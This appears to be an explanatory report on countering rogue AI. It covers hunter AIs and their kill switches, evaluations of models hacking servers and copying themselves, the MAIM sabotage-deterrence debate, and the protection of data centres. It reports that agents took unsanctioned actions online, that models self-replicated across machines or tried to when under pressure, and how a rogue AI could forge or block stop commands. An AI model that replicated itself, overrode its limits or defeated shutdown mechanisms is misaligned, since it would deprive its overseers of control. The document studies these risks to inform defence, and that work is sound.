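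AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. At the same rate, about 800 of 10,000 hunters would act without authorisation, and their operators might have no quick way to stop them. The comparison is crude, because AISI had deliberately given its agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters, and a hunter's developers would presumably train it for the task.

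### The hunter's advantage in compute

A rogue AI would probably have to steal computing power from many machines and get past their defences, while governments and companies could give a hunter AI whole data centres. The 13 large American sites in Epoch AI's late-2025 count averaged about 190,000 H100-equivalents each. Vermeer thinks this advantage in compute might make up for the restraints on a hunter, provided that an AI's ability depends on how much compute it has.

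The extra compute would probably help most before the hunter is released. If investigators had captured a copy of the rogue AI, the hunter's developers could run thousands of trial hunts against it on an isolated network. Once released, a hunter on a small device could use only that device's chip, unless it could reach its data centre over the internet. If the rogue AI had already got into the big data centres, the hunter might have no advantage.

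### The off switch

Vermeer warns that a rogue AI could discover a kill switch in digital vermin and use it against them. A hunter with a kill switch would have the same weakness. Because copies of the hunter would be running on machines the rogue AI controlled, the rogue AI would have plenty of chances to look for the switch.

The developers could make the switch respond only to a command signed with a secret key. But if the rogue AI stole the key, it could disable every hunter at once, the same risk as with a kill switch in chips. It could also try to block a genuine stop command, or alter a captured hunter so that the command no longer worked.

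Vermeer treats the switch as optional for vermin, partly because of this weakness and partly because stopping the AI might matter more than cleaning up afterwards. Leaving the switch out of a hunter would be much riskier, because a hunter would have to be more capable than vermin to do its job.

### The Welchia worm

Someone tried a much simpler version of this remedy in 2003. On 11 August, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) called Blaster began spreading through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Infections peaked two days later. About a week after Blaster appeared, a second worm, Welchia, began entering computers through the same flaw. It deleted any copy of Blaster it found, then tried to install Microsoft's fix so that Blaster could not return.

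Welchia deleted Blaster, but Microsoft said it did not always install the fix. Its search for new machines also created so much traffic that it clogged some networks, including the US Navy's. The owners had not agreed to any of this, and their staff had a second worm to remove.

Welchia was programmed to delete itself at the start of 2004. An expiry date avoids the need for a stop command, which an opponent might forge or block. But a rogue AI that controls a computer could set the clock forward and make the hunter delete itself.

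Blaster was a simple program that exploited a known flaw and had no defences against removal. A hunter/killer AI would face a much harder opponent and need far more freedom to act than Welchia had, so it could do more damage if it went wrong.

### Can present systems copy themselves?

The need for a hunter depends on whether an AI can spread without human help. Tests of this ability also give some idea of whether anyone could build digital vermin or a hunter, since both would have to spread too.

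AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of 20 evaluations published in April 2025, divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining the AI's own weights, getting money or compute, setting up a copy on a new machine, and keeping the copy running while people try to regain control. On 15 of the 20 evaluations, the best of the seven models AISI tested had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Every model failed a simulated version of the identity checks banks require.

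On 11 of these evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. AISI found that two models exceeded 60 per cent by summer 2025, although it still considered them unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. The models were better at getting money and compute than at setting up copies and keeping them running, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

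*RepliBench* tests each ability separately, so a model could pass every test and still fail to combine them. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told each model to break into a server they had built with one simple security flaw, put a copy of a model on it and get the copy working. Some models refused in some runs.

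| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy | Success rate excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 43 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 40 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 50 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 127 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 82 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model that anyone can download, because their own weights stay on their developers' servers. Smaller Qwen models copied themselves. One of them, Qwen3.6-27B, runs on a single data-centre chip and succeeded in 33 per cent of the runs in which it did not refuse. In another experiment, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction and left it alone. It spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes,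 and each new copy attacked the next machine.

The servers were much easier targets than most real ones. They had none of the defences a company would normally use, and the researchers told the models where to find the servers. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding vulnerable machines with a suitable chip.

Anthropic looked at cheaper targets, such as smart ovens and television boxes, which are often badly secured. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that in October 2026 the company found that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps needed to replicate but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests that left out some security steps. Anthropic estimated that small models could replicate on their own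 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

A model with nine billion parameters ran on eight of the nine types of hardware that Anthropic tried, according to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*. Anthropic has not shown a rogue AI spreading through real homes. If one did, a hunter AI would have to remove it from devices, such as ovens, that their owners may not know can run an AI.

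How fast an AI spread would determine how long people had to prepare a hunter. One copy becomes about a thousand after ten doublings. Air and colleagues report that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so at one doubling an hour, an AI would reach a thousand copies in ten hours. Anthropic expects that an AI on household devices might need days to double. At three days per doubling, reaching a thousand copies would take a month. The slower estimate is probably more realistic at present, because an AI could not count on finding a new, badly defended machine every hour. But people may not notice the spread for some time. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion.

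The evidence that a model would try to spread without instructions is weaker. Air and colleagues note that AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. They also cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that over half of the models they tested tried to replicate when under operational pressure and with access to a group of connected machines.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication "Speculative" because the two studies it assessed had conflicting results. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely replication is. The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, before Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 came out.

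### Using the options together

Vermeer considers none of his three options a complete answer, and suggests a layered strategy. AI tools could attack the rogue AI first. An internet shutdown could then stop surviving copies from spreading and coordinating. HEMP would be a last resort if the threat was still existential, especially if the AI controlled robots or other machinery.

The order matters because the options can interfere with one another. If the internet shutdown came first, hunters would lose contact with their data centres and their operators. Even in Vermeer's order, any hunters still running when the internet went down would lose contact, and a command to stop might never reach them. HEMP could destroy the hunters' computers along with the AI's. Vermeer accepts that all the options together might not be enough.

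He concludes that existing technical tools may not work against an AI that has already spread around the world, since each depends on assumptions that would be hard to meet even if governments accepted heavy damage. He thinks AI tools are more likely to work than HEMP or a shutdown, and calls for more research into these and other options. But he is comparing tools that nobody has built with weapons and networks whose limits are much better known, so the AI tools' weaknesses may not have shown up yet.

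Another conclusion is that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis. With agreements in place, countries could respond together at local, regional and national levels, and might avoid the damage of a single global measure.

He also concludes that preventing such a crisis is especially important because there may be no good way to end one. He mentions AI safety research, guardrail AI and stopping development as possible approaches, but does not compare them.

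Other specialists do not appear to have published a detailed reply. Vox judged the three options more favourably than Vermeer did, writing that all had "a mixed chance of success", but agreed that people are badly unprepared. Vermeer told Vox that people suggest "wild options" without considering whether they would work or would cause as many problems as they solved. One of the options he left for later study, such as measures built into hardware, may be better.

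## Deterring rivals by threatening their AI projects

A government that could wreck a rival's AI project might be able to make the rival hold back just by threatening to do so. This is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI companies.

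The proposal for this kind of deterrence combines a prediction with advice, and a reader can accept the prediction but reject the advice. The prediction is that powerful states will sabotage any AI project that might let a rival dominate them, and that states will hold back from such projects because they expect sabotage. The advice is that governments should keep large AI projects vulnerable to sabotage and make clear in advance how they would escalate.

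### The prediction

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the first state to control a superintelligence might use new cyberweapons or drones to subdue other countries without affecting their nuclear deterrents. It might also find their submarines and mobile missile launchers, or shoot down the missiles they fired, so that they could no longer threaten nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a strategic monopoly.

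Other countries would also be in danger if the leading state lost control of its AI, so they have a reason to stop the project whether or not they expect that state to keep control.

The leading state might pull ahead suddenly through what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, which on paper would match the output of a million researchers. Even if AI research as a whole sped up only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year. They think a state that started a recursion at full speed would probably lose control of it, but that a government afraid of losing the race might take the risk.

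They predict that a state facing such a project would rather attack it than wait. As precedents, they cite the philosopher Bertrand Russell's proposal, despite his usual pacifism, for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States' consideration of crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so the two cases are good evidence that people think about preventive strikes on nuclear programmes, but not that governments carry them out.

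The prediction also requires sabotage to be fairly easy. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later essay by Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), points to lax security at most AI developers, data centres too large and hot to bury easily, and a fragile supply of chips. (Adam Khoja also works at the Center for AI Safety.) Protecting all of this would take money and time away from the race. Even without a treaty, a state should therefore expect to lose its project if any one capable rival finds it threatening enough.

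### From spying to war

Hendrycks and colleagues rank possible actions from the mildest to the most dangerous. The last column of the table is an inference about what the victim would notice.

| Step | Examples | What the victim would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on a developer's staff, messages and buildings | Usually nothing |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, secretly degrading a training run, making chips fail more often | Faults that might have an innocent cause |
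| Overt sabotage | Deleting code, openly disrupting a data centre or its power plant by cyberattack | An attack, perhaps without a clear culprit |
| Physical attack | Bombing a data centre or its power plant | An attack, and usually the culprit |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI | The beginning of a war |

They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, because cyberattacks and insiders could do enough damage. The ladder gives the rival a chance to back down at each step. *Refining MAIM* adds that the ladder also helps an attacker that is unsure how well the milder steps will work, because it can try them before doing anything worse. David Abecassis wrote this essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, but the essay does not represent the views of the whole institute.

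The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could still destroy the other after being hit. But MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to disable a project before its owner can use the result. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They call this pre-emption, but an attack on a project still months or years from superintelligence would be preventive rather than pre-emptive.

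MAIM is also meant to achieve less than MAD. MAD has helped prevent nuclear war for decades, whereas MAIM would only have to hold off the most dangerous AI projects for some years, until states could check on one another more reliably. States would still have nuclear weapons, and one whose data centres were attacked could threaten to use them.

### The advice

Several of the paper's recommendations are meant to stop sabotage from turning into war. Governments would explain their escalation ladders to one another so that nobody mistook a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of an invasion. They would improve their cyberweapons so they could avoid using bombs, and build large data centres far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos. They would also agree not to harden these data centres, following the example of the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences, although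 critics dispute whether this would make anyone safer.

Other measures would help a state decide whether an attack was justified. Inspectors could check that a data centre was running ordinary services rather than a dangerous project. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually do the inspecting, since they could examine secret code on site and report only whether the owner was following the rules. The researchers admit this is speculative. They also propose joint off-switches, and tighter control of AI chips to keep terrorists and reckless governments out of the standoff.

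Two pieces of this advice conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues like covert cyberattacks partly because training runs are unpredictable, which makes sabotage hard to recognise. But they also say that every state must know its rivals are ready to attack. A developer that blames a failed training run on bad luck learns nothing about its rival's intentions and will probably start the run again.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who work on AI policy, complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the paper does not make clear whether it describes how states will behave or how they should. They assess only the prediction. An anonymous commenter on their article agreed that the paper could have been clearer, and separated the prediction from the recommendation. On this reading, the descriptive claim is that states can spy on and cripple large AI projects, and have good reason to do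 so if a rival gets far ahead or seems likely to lose control. The recommendation is to keep such projects vulnerable even if technology changes, for example if developers learn to train large models on scattered chips.

### When an attack looks worthwhile

A simple calculation helps to show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a government estimates a probability *p* that a rival's project will end in disaster for it. An attack has a probability *q* of preventing that disaster, the loss from the disaster would be *L*, and the expected cost of the attack and any retaliation is *R*. The government gains from attacking if:

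*p* × *q* × *L* > *R*

Suppose, for illustration, that *L* is 100, *q* is 0.5 and *R* is 5. An analyst who puts *p* at 0.2 expects an attack to be worth 10 before subtracting *R*, and so should advise attacking. Another analyst who has seen the same intelligence but puts *p* at 0.05 expects it to be worth only 2.5, and so should advise against it. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so no past cases can show which analyst is right.

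The lowest value of *p* that would justify an attack is *R* ÷ (*q* × *L*). It changes a great deal with the other estimates:

| Situation | *q* | *R* | Lowest *p* that justifies an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.5 | 5 | 10% |
| The attack would probably only cause a delay | 0.1 | 5 | 50% |
| Retaliation would be costly | 0.5 | 20 | 40% |
| Retaliation would be devastating | 0.5 | 60 | No value is high enough |

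The calculation compares attacking only with doing nothing. A government could also negotiate, or wait a month for better intelligence, and either might be better than attacking or doing nothing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, uses game theory to treat the race as a series of decisions by the United States and China, which is closer to how such a crisis would unfold.

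For deterrence to work, the rival also has to guess these numbers roughly correctly. If Washington thinks Beijing's estimate of *p* is 0.05 when it is really 0.2, Washington may continue with a project that Beijing is about to attack.

### Would the winner dominate everyone else?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the disaster is as likely as MAIM assumes. They wrote in 2025 that China was only about six months behind the United States, and that gradual progress might keep any country from ever getting far ahead. A country that did fall behind could steal the leader's model weights. It might also protect its nuclear weapons well enough to still be able to retaliate.

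Hendrycks and Khoja reply that six months could be a very long time during a recursion. They note that most leading AI companies plan to automate AI research, and that governments can't base their security on the hope that these plans will fail. The unsigned commenter accepts that states would have less reason to attack if they were confident the gap would stay small. The commenter also counts stealing weights as a kind of attack under MAIM, because it narrows the gap.

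The case for MAIM therefore depends heavily on how fast a recursion would be. A slow one would give rivals time to catch up, so they would have less reason to risk a war. A very fast one would make the leader much more dangerous but leave rivals hardly any time to stop the recursion. MAIM works best if a recursion takes long enough for rivals to notice and respond, but not long enough for them to catch up.

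### Unclear red lines

A country under nuclear attack knows at once that its rival has crossed a line. Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI development has no equally clear moment. A state could advance in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war, until it had what it wanted.

Hendrycks has suggested drawing a red line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research entirely by themselves. Abecassis, in the MIRI essay, thinks this is much too late. By then the rival may be very close to superintelligence, and some people expect the last stage to go too quickly for anyone to respond. Each new model also does a little more of the research, so there may be no particular day on which the rival crosses the line.

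Moving the line earlier causes other problems. A model that is better at ordinary programming will usually be better at AI research too, so a ban on the dangerous skill would also cover a useful product. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often find ways to improve a model after training it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to disrupt it. If that proved too optimistic, inspections could help states enforce an earlier line. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have never said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American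 power grid.

This comparison only partly supports their argument. Everyone would notice if the American grid went down, and the uncertainty is about how Washington would respond. With AI research, the other side may not know that anything has happened. An ambiguous threat can deter a government that knows it is being provocative, but it is much less useful against one that thinks it is just improving its software.

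Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating large numbers of them in data centres. Both are easier to observe than a model's abilities. But states would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI and make their threats before they had clear evidence of a dangerous project.

### Seeing what a rival is doing

Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show what its chips are computing. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state might hide a project underground or spread it over many sites. A rival that knew about the project might still misjudge how dangerous the AI was. Jason Ross Arnold, another critic whom Hendrycks and Khoja answer, worries that a sudden advance could surprise other states.

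MAIM's main remedy is inspection, which Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to obtain by threatening sabotage. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs to know what its rival is doing before it can make a credible threat about it, but under MAIM it needs the threat to find out. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something else, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI. But that would look much more like blackmail, and Abecassis thinks the rival would have good reason to resist.

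Hendrycks and Khoja don't answer this point directly. They agree that poor visibility makes war more likely, but argue that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, with or without MAIM. They also point out that intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI projects and don't need a new policy to continue.

Abandoning MAIM would not make a rival's project any easier to see, but states need good intelligence more when their doctrine is to attack under certain conditions than when it is to wait. Espionage might also work better for one side than the other. If Harris and Harris are right that Chinese intelligence has penetrated all the leading American developers, Beijing may know a good deal about their work, but that does not help Washington learn what Chinese laboratories are doing.

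In "Racing Toward Clarity", an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, could make the strategic situation more stable.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

A threat deters only if the other side believes it. Wildeford and Delaney note that most governments regard training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. MAIM would require them to see some training runs as grounds for an attack. Leaders would also have to be very sure that a rival's project threatened their country's survival before they risked a war over it. The US government might mistake a real Chinese threat for a bluff.

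Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials learn what superintelligence could do, and suggest that MAD would also have sounded absurd in 1930. They also reject two of the differences from MAD that Wildeford and Delaney emphasise. They argue that MAIM does not need anyone to survive an attack and retaliate, because the attack comes first. The victim also does not need to know who was responsible, since the fear of losing an expensive project could discourage a state from starting one, whoever might attack it.

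The history of nuclear weapons gives little reason to think that threatening a rival's AI projects would work. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme but did not, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. North Korea also got nuclear weapons despite decades of threats and sanctions. Israel did bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor, and the United States has attacked Iran's nuclear programme, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both do. Leaders might still act differently over superintelligence, and attack to preserve their nuclear deterrent if they feared losing it altogether.

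### Attacks that only delay

Abecassis distinguishes two kinds of deterrence. In deterrence by denial, a state tries to convince a rival that its plan will fail. In deterrence by punishment, the state threatens to make the rival worse off even if the plan succeeds. Sabotaging an AI project is a form of denial, so it deters well only if the rival expects the sabotage to work.

He doubts it would, because developers watch training closely and can return to an earlier checkpoint. Even Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. The published model of strikes on compute, which assumes far more destructive attacks, gives an overall delay of roughly one to five years.

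Abecassis has also taken part in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players act as governments or companies. The American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects, but both continued more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even bombing stopped AI development. He says this is a small sample, and the results depend on what the organisers assumed sabotage could do.

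Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND raise a related problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives in to the threat has to stop its project. If the worst the attacker can do is end that project by sabotage, the state may as well carry on and hope that the attack fails.

*Against racing to AGI* contains a table of payoffs that helps to show how large a threat would have to be to deter a state from racing. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum use it to set out the case for racing, which they reject. Two states get 3 points each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither raced than if both did.

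Now suppose that any state that races also expects to lose some points to sabotage. An expected loss of 2 points would deter a state whose rival is holding back, because racing would gain it only 1 extra point. If its rival is racing, racing would gain it 2 extra points, so the same expected loss would leave it indifferent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, so a government can't use these numbers to work out how much sabotage would be enough. The example does show that sabotage can remove the incentive to race without being certain to succeed, provided the expected loss is large enough. They regard carefully designed deterrence as a possible alternative to racing, although they put more weight on cooperation.

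Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence. A determined rival would have to spend heavily on protection, which would leave less for research. States could also direct their threats at the riskiest methods, especially a recursion, to push the rival towards safer ones. If the rival ignored every warning and fortified its project, other governments would at least know how determined it was.

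This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a rival, but it is a weaker claim than the original. Hendrycks and colleagues first argued that a state seeking a monopoly must expect to lose its project before finishing it. If attacks only slow the project, a government that believes its survival depends on winning the race will probably accept the delay. Abecassis concludes that the attacker would then have to threaten punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and that this would be far more likely to lead to war.

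### Escalation

Even a cyberattack could lead to a much larger conflict. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear policy review of 2018, which said that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. In the calculation above, if nuclear war counted as a loss of 100, each percentage point of risk would add 1 to *R*. At a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war, even the more worried of the two analysts would not advise an attack.

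Rehman and his colleagues also fear that a state might attack too early because its intelligence was wrong. They call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state trying to dominate everyone else is the coercive one, and that sabotage would be self-defence. Their answer depends on whether the rival is really seeking dominance, which the attacker may not know. China might see a large American project as an attempt to dominate it, while the Americans might see it as protection against a Chinese one.

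Hendrycks and Khoja reply more broadly that a race to superintelligence would cause these tensions anyway. Without agreed steps or inspections, frightened states might attack early and with little warning. They suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it could neither steal the best models nor disrupt their development. MAIM is supposed to give such a country milder options. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also count preventive war among the main risks of racing, especially if the leading state can't convince others that it would not use AGI to dominate them.

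Milder options reduce the risk of war only if the victim recognises them as mild. Secretly damaging a training run might look like preparation for a larger attack, and a cyberattack on a power plant might cut power to a nearby town as well as a data centre. Neither the United States nor China has agreed to treat attacks on AI projects as separate from other attacks.

Instead of accepting such a threat, the United States could promise massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, protect them, and keep their progress secret. Wildeford and Delaney, who describe this strategy, call it risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. The unsigned commenter called the threat of all-out retaliation a plausible but destabilising way to escape MAIM. If both countries adopted the strategy, each would be less able to stop the other's project and would know less about its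 progress.

### The CNAS report on strikes against China

In September 2026 a public argument broke out over whether the United States should prepare to bomb Chinese data centres. It began with *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Washington organisation that had earlier proposed licensed AI chips. Jacob Stokes, who wrote it, is deputy director of the centre's Indo-Pacific programme and worked at the White House under President Obama.

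The report's summary is more cautious than much of the coverage. Stokes writes that neither country would automatically dominate the other by building AGI, since it would still have to turn the technology into wealth or military power. He also finds that AGI has so far mattered less to China's AI developers than to those in Silicon Valley. Both points weaken the case for a preventive strike, because they make a Chinese victory seem either less likely or less harmful.

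His recommendations include new diplomatic channels with China and better ways to track progress towards AGI. He also recommends that the United States hold an exercise to work out when and how it might stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to steal or copy the technology if China gets it first. Neither the summary nor the recommendations mention military strikes.

TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes other passages of the report as discussing sabotage, then cyberattacks that "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and finally attacks with missiles and bombs. Stokes calls the last option the most dangerous. One quotation refers to sabotaging "the leading state's AGI systems", which suggests that he was partly listing what a country that had fallen behind might do, although the headline presents bombing as advice.

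At an online event the week after publication, Stokes said that American agencies should start considering what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He added that officials could "work backwards" from the technology to the policy, as earlier officials had done with nuclear weapons. Futurism then combined this remark with a passage about bombing, as though he had written both in the report.

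The account became simpler as it spread. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, described the report as "suggesting military strikes on Chinese data centers". The title also attributes the proposal to the think tank, but CNAS (2025) states that it takes no institutional positions and its publications reflect only their authors' views.

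The Chinese state newspaper Global Times responded with an editorial, *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, which called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warned that Stokes's ideas could become official policy. It also pointed out that China and the United States are both nuclear powers, and that American analysts had warned of a war between them.

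The editorial suggests that Hendrycks and Khoja will have to wait some time for governments to accept sabotage of AI projects as self-defence, though it is not a statement of how Beijing would respond to an attack. The coverage is also a small example of how easily states could misread one another under MAIM. Within about a week, some headlines were describing a recommendation to hold an exercise and a discussion of possible options as a proposal to bomb Chinese data centres.

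## Protecting AI from attack, and the countermeasures that follow

Supporters of MAIM want large AI projects to stay vulnerable, but the owners of those projects have good reasons to protect them. The 2026 strikes put some data centres out of service for months. An owner can defend a site against aircraft and drones, bury it, spread its chips across several locations, keep spare capacity or tighten security. Each of these measures stops some attacks but not others.

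### Air defence

A data centre can have the same defences as an airbase, with radars to find incoming drones, and guns, missiles or jammers to stop them. But interceptor missiles are expensive. A Patriot, the best-known American one, costs about $4 million, while estimates for the Iranian-designed Shahed attack drone run from about $20,000 to $50,000, so an attacker can afford to send more drones than the defender has missiles. Guns and small interceptor drones are much cheaper, but they can't stop a ballistic missile.

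The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) estimates that American data centres need an extra $2 billion for cyber and physical defences by 2030. That would buy about 500 Patriot missiles, without radars, launchers or crews. The estimate is rough, since it relies on a property adviser's guide to construction prices, and it clearly doesn't cover missile defence at every large site.

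Companies generally can't shoot down aircraft over their own buildings, so governments would have to do much of this work. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls for an American policy that deters attacks on data as well as on people.

Distance protects data centres less than it used to. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, cites the strikes on Moscow and the Gulf as evidence that no data centre is safe just because it is far from the front. Air defences on a border also miss drones launched from inside the country. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with drones it had smuggled deep into Russia and launched from nearby.

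### Burying a data centre

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre takes three to five times as long to build as one on the surface. If a surface site takes two years, an underground one would take six to ten.

The delay puts a developer at a disadvantage because everyone else keeps building. If capacity keeps doubling every ten months, the largest site will be about five times bigger after two years and nearly 150 times bigger after six. The trend will probably slow long before then, but the bunker might still be too small by the time it opens.

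Burying a data centre protects its chips, but its power lines, cooling equipment and data cables still have to reach the surface, where an attacker can hit them. The American Security Project reports that cooling a medium-sized data centre takes about 110 million gallons of water a year, and that larger ones use up to 5 million gallons a day. A successful attack on the water supply would shut down the chips without damaging them. Burial also does not protect against a corrupt employee or malicious software.

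Iran's Fordow uranium enrichment plant gives some idea of what burial can achieve. Iran built it inside a mountain, out of reach of most bombs. This reduced the number of countries that could attack it from the air, but not to zero. The United States had a 13.6-tonne bomb for such targets and dropped 12 of them on Fordow in June 2025. Israel, which by then had been bombing Iran for more than a week, had no comparable weapon.

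### Dispersal and spare capacity

Ukraine protected its government records by moving them abroad. By mid-2022 ministries, universities and companies had moved more than ten petabytes of data to the cloud, according to the Atlantic Council (2026).

Chips are harder to spread out than files. Suppose an attacker has 20 missiles, each with an 80 per cent chance of destroying the site it is aimed at. If the defender's chips are split equally among ten sites, the attacker can fire two missiles at each, and on average only 4 per cent of the chips survive. If the same chips are split equally among 100 sites, an average of 84 per cent survive. But scattered chips are less useful for training one large model, and the defender has 100 buildings to guard. If all the sites run the same software, one cyberattack might also reach them all.

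Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026), in *When the Cloud Becomes a Target*, urge governments to prioritize geographic dispersion, but the industry is mostly doing the opposite. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* lists American projects that include an 11-gigawatt site in Texas and a 7.2-gigawatt site in Montana, and warns that such campuses concentrate enormous economic and military value in a few fixed places.

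Spare capacity helps an owner recover from an attack, though it doesn't prevent one. The most complete version, which engineers call 2N, duplicates the power, cooling and AI hardware. For a site like Stargate Abilene that would cost roughly another $32 billion, and the second set has to be at another site or the same raid may destroy both. Even a rich company would struggle to find the space. American Security Project reports that only about 1 per cent of data centre space is available, and that about 60 per cent of the capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026. Keeping spare transformers and pumps is much cheaper and would shorten repairs, but it can't replace lost chips.

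### Security inside and outside the fence

Tighter security costs less than fortifying buildings with concrete. A developer can vet its staff, limit who has access to the model weights and keep its most valuable models off ordinary networks. American federal law does not require background checks for people with access to commercial AI data centres, so there is room to improve.

The main drawbacks of personnel security are slower work and a smaller choice of staff. A developer that excluded everyone whom a foreign government might pressure could lose many of its best researchers. Vetting also offers no protection against missile strikes.

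Data centres also depend on power and water from utilities their owners don't control, and hackers have broken into utilities of this kind. The Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon spent ten months inside the systems of a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. In November 2023, hackers working for Iran's Revolutionary Guards broke into a controller at a water authority in Pennsylvania and forced the staff to run the system by hand.

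### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, one state's measures for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond. Suppose the United States starts burying its largest data centre because it fears sabotage. China can see the digging but can't be sure of the motive, and whatever the motive, China will find it harder to stop an American project that later becomes dangerous. It might respond by burying its own data centres, building better bombs, recruiting more spies or speeding up its research. American officials would then notice the bombs and the spies and conclude that they were right to dig. Both countries would have spent a great deal without either becoming safer.

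In a 1978 article, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worse when states can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, and when attacking is easier than defending. When both are true, even governments that want only to be left alone may end up preparing for war.

AI does badly on the first condition because, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out in the Perry World House collection, military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. A thick concrete roof on a data centre is plainly defensive, but outsiders cannot tell whether the chips under it are being used to design medicines or weapons.

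Jervis's second condition is the offence-defence balance. One simple measure is the amount an attacker must spend to overcome a protection, divided by the cost of that protection. If a $100 million roof forces the attacker to spend $300 million on better bombs, the ratio is 3 and the defender has the advantage. If a $4 million missile shoots down a $35,000 drone, the ratio is about 0.009. The missile may still be worth firing to protect a $32 billion building, but the defender will run out of missiles before the attacker runs out of drones.

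James Fearon, also writing in the Perry World House collection, guesses that advanced AI would favour defence in conventional war. Better sensors and targeting help whoever is shooting at exposed troops, and attackers have to expose theirs by crossing open ground to take territory. This argument is sensible for invasions but applies much less to data centres, because an attacker can hit one with a drone without having to occupy it.

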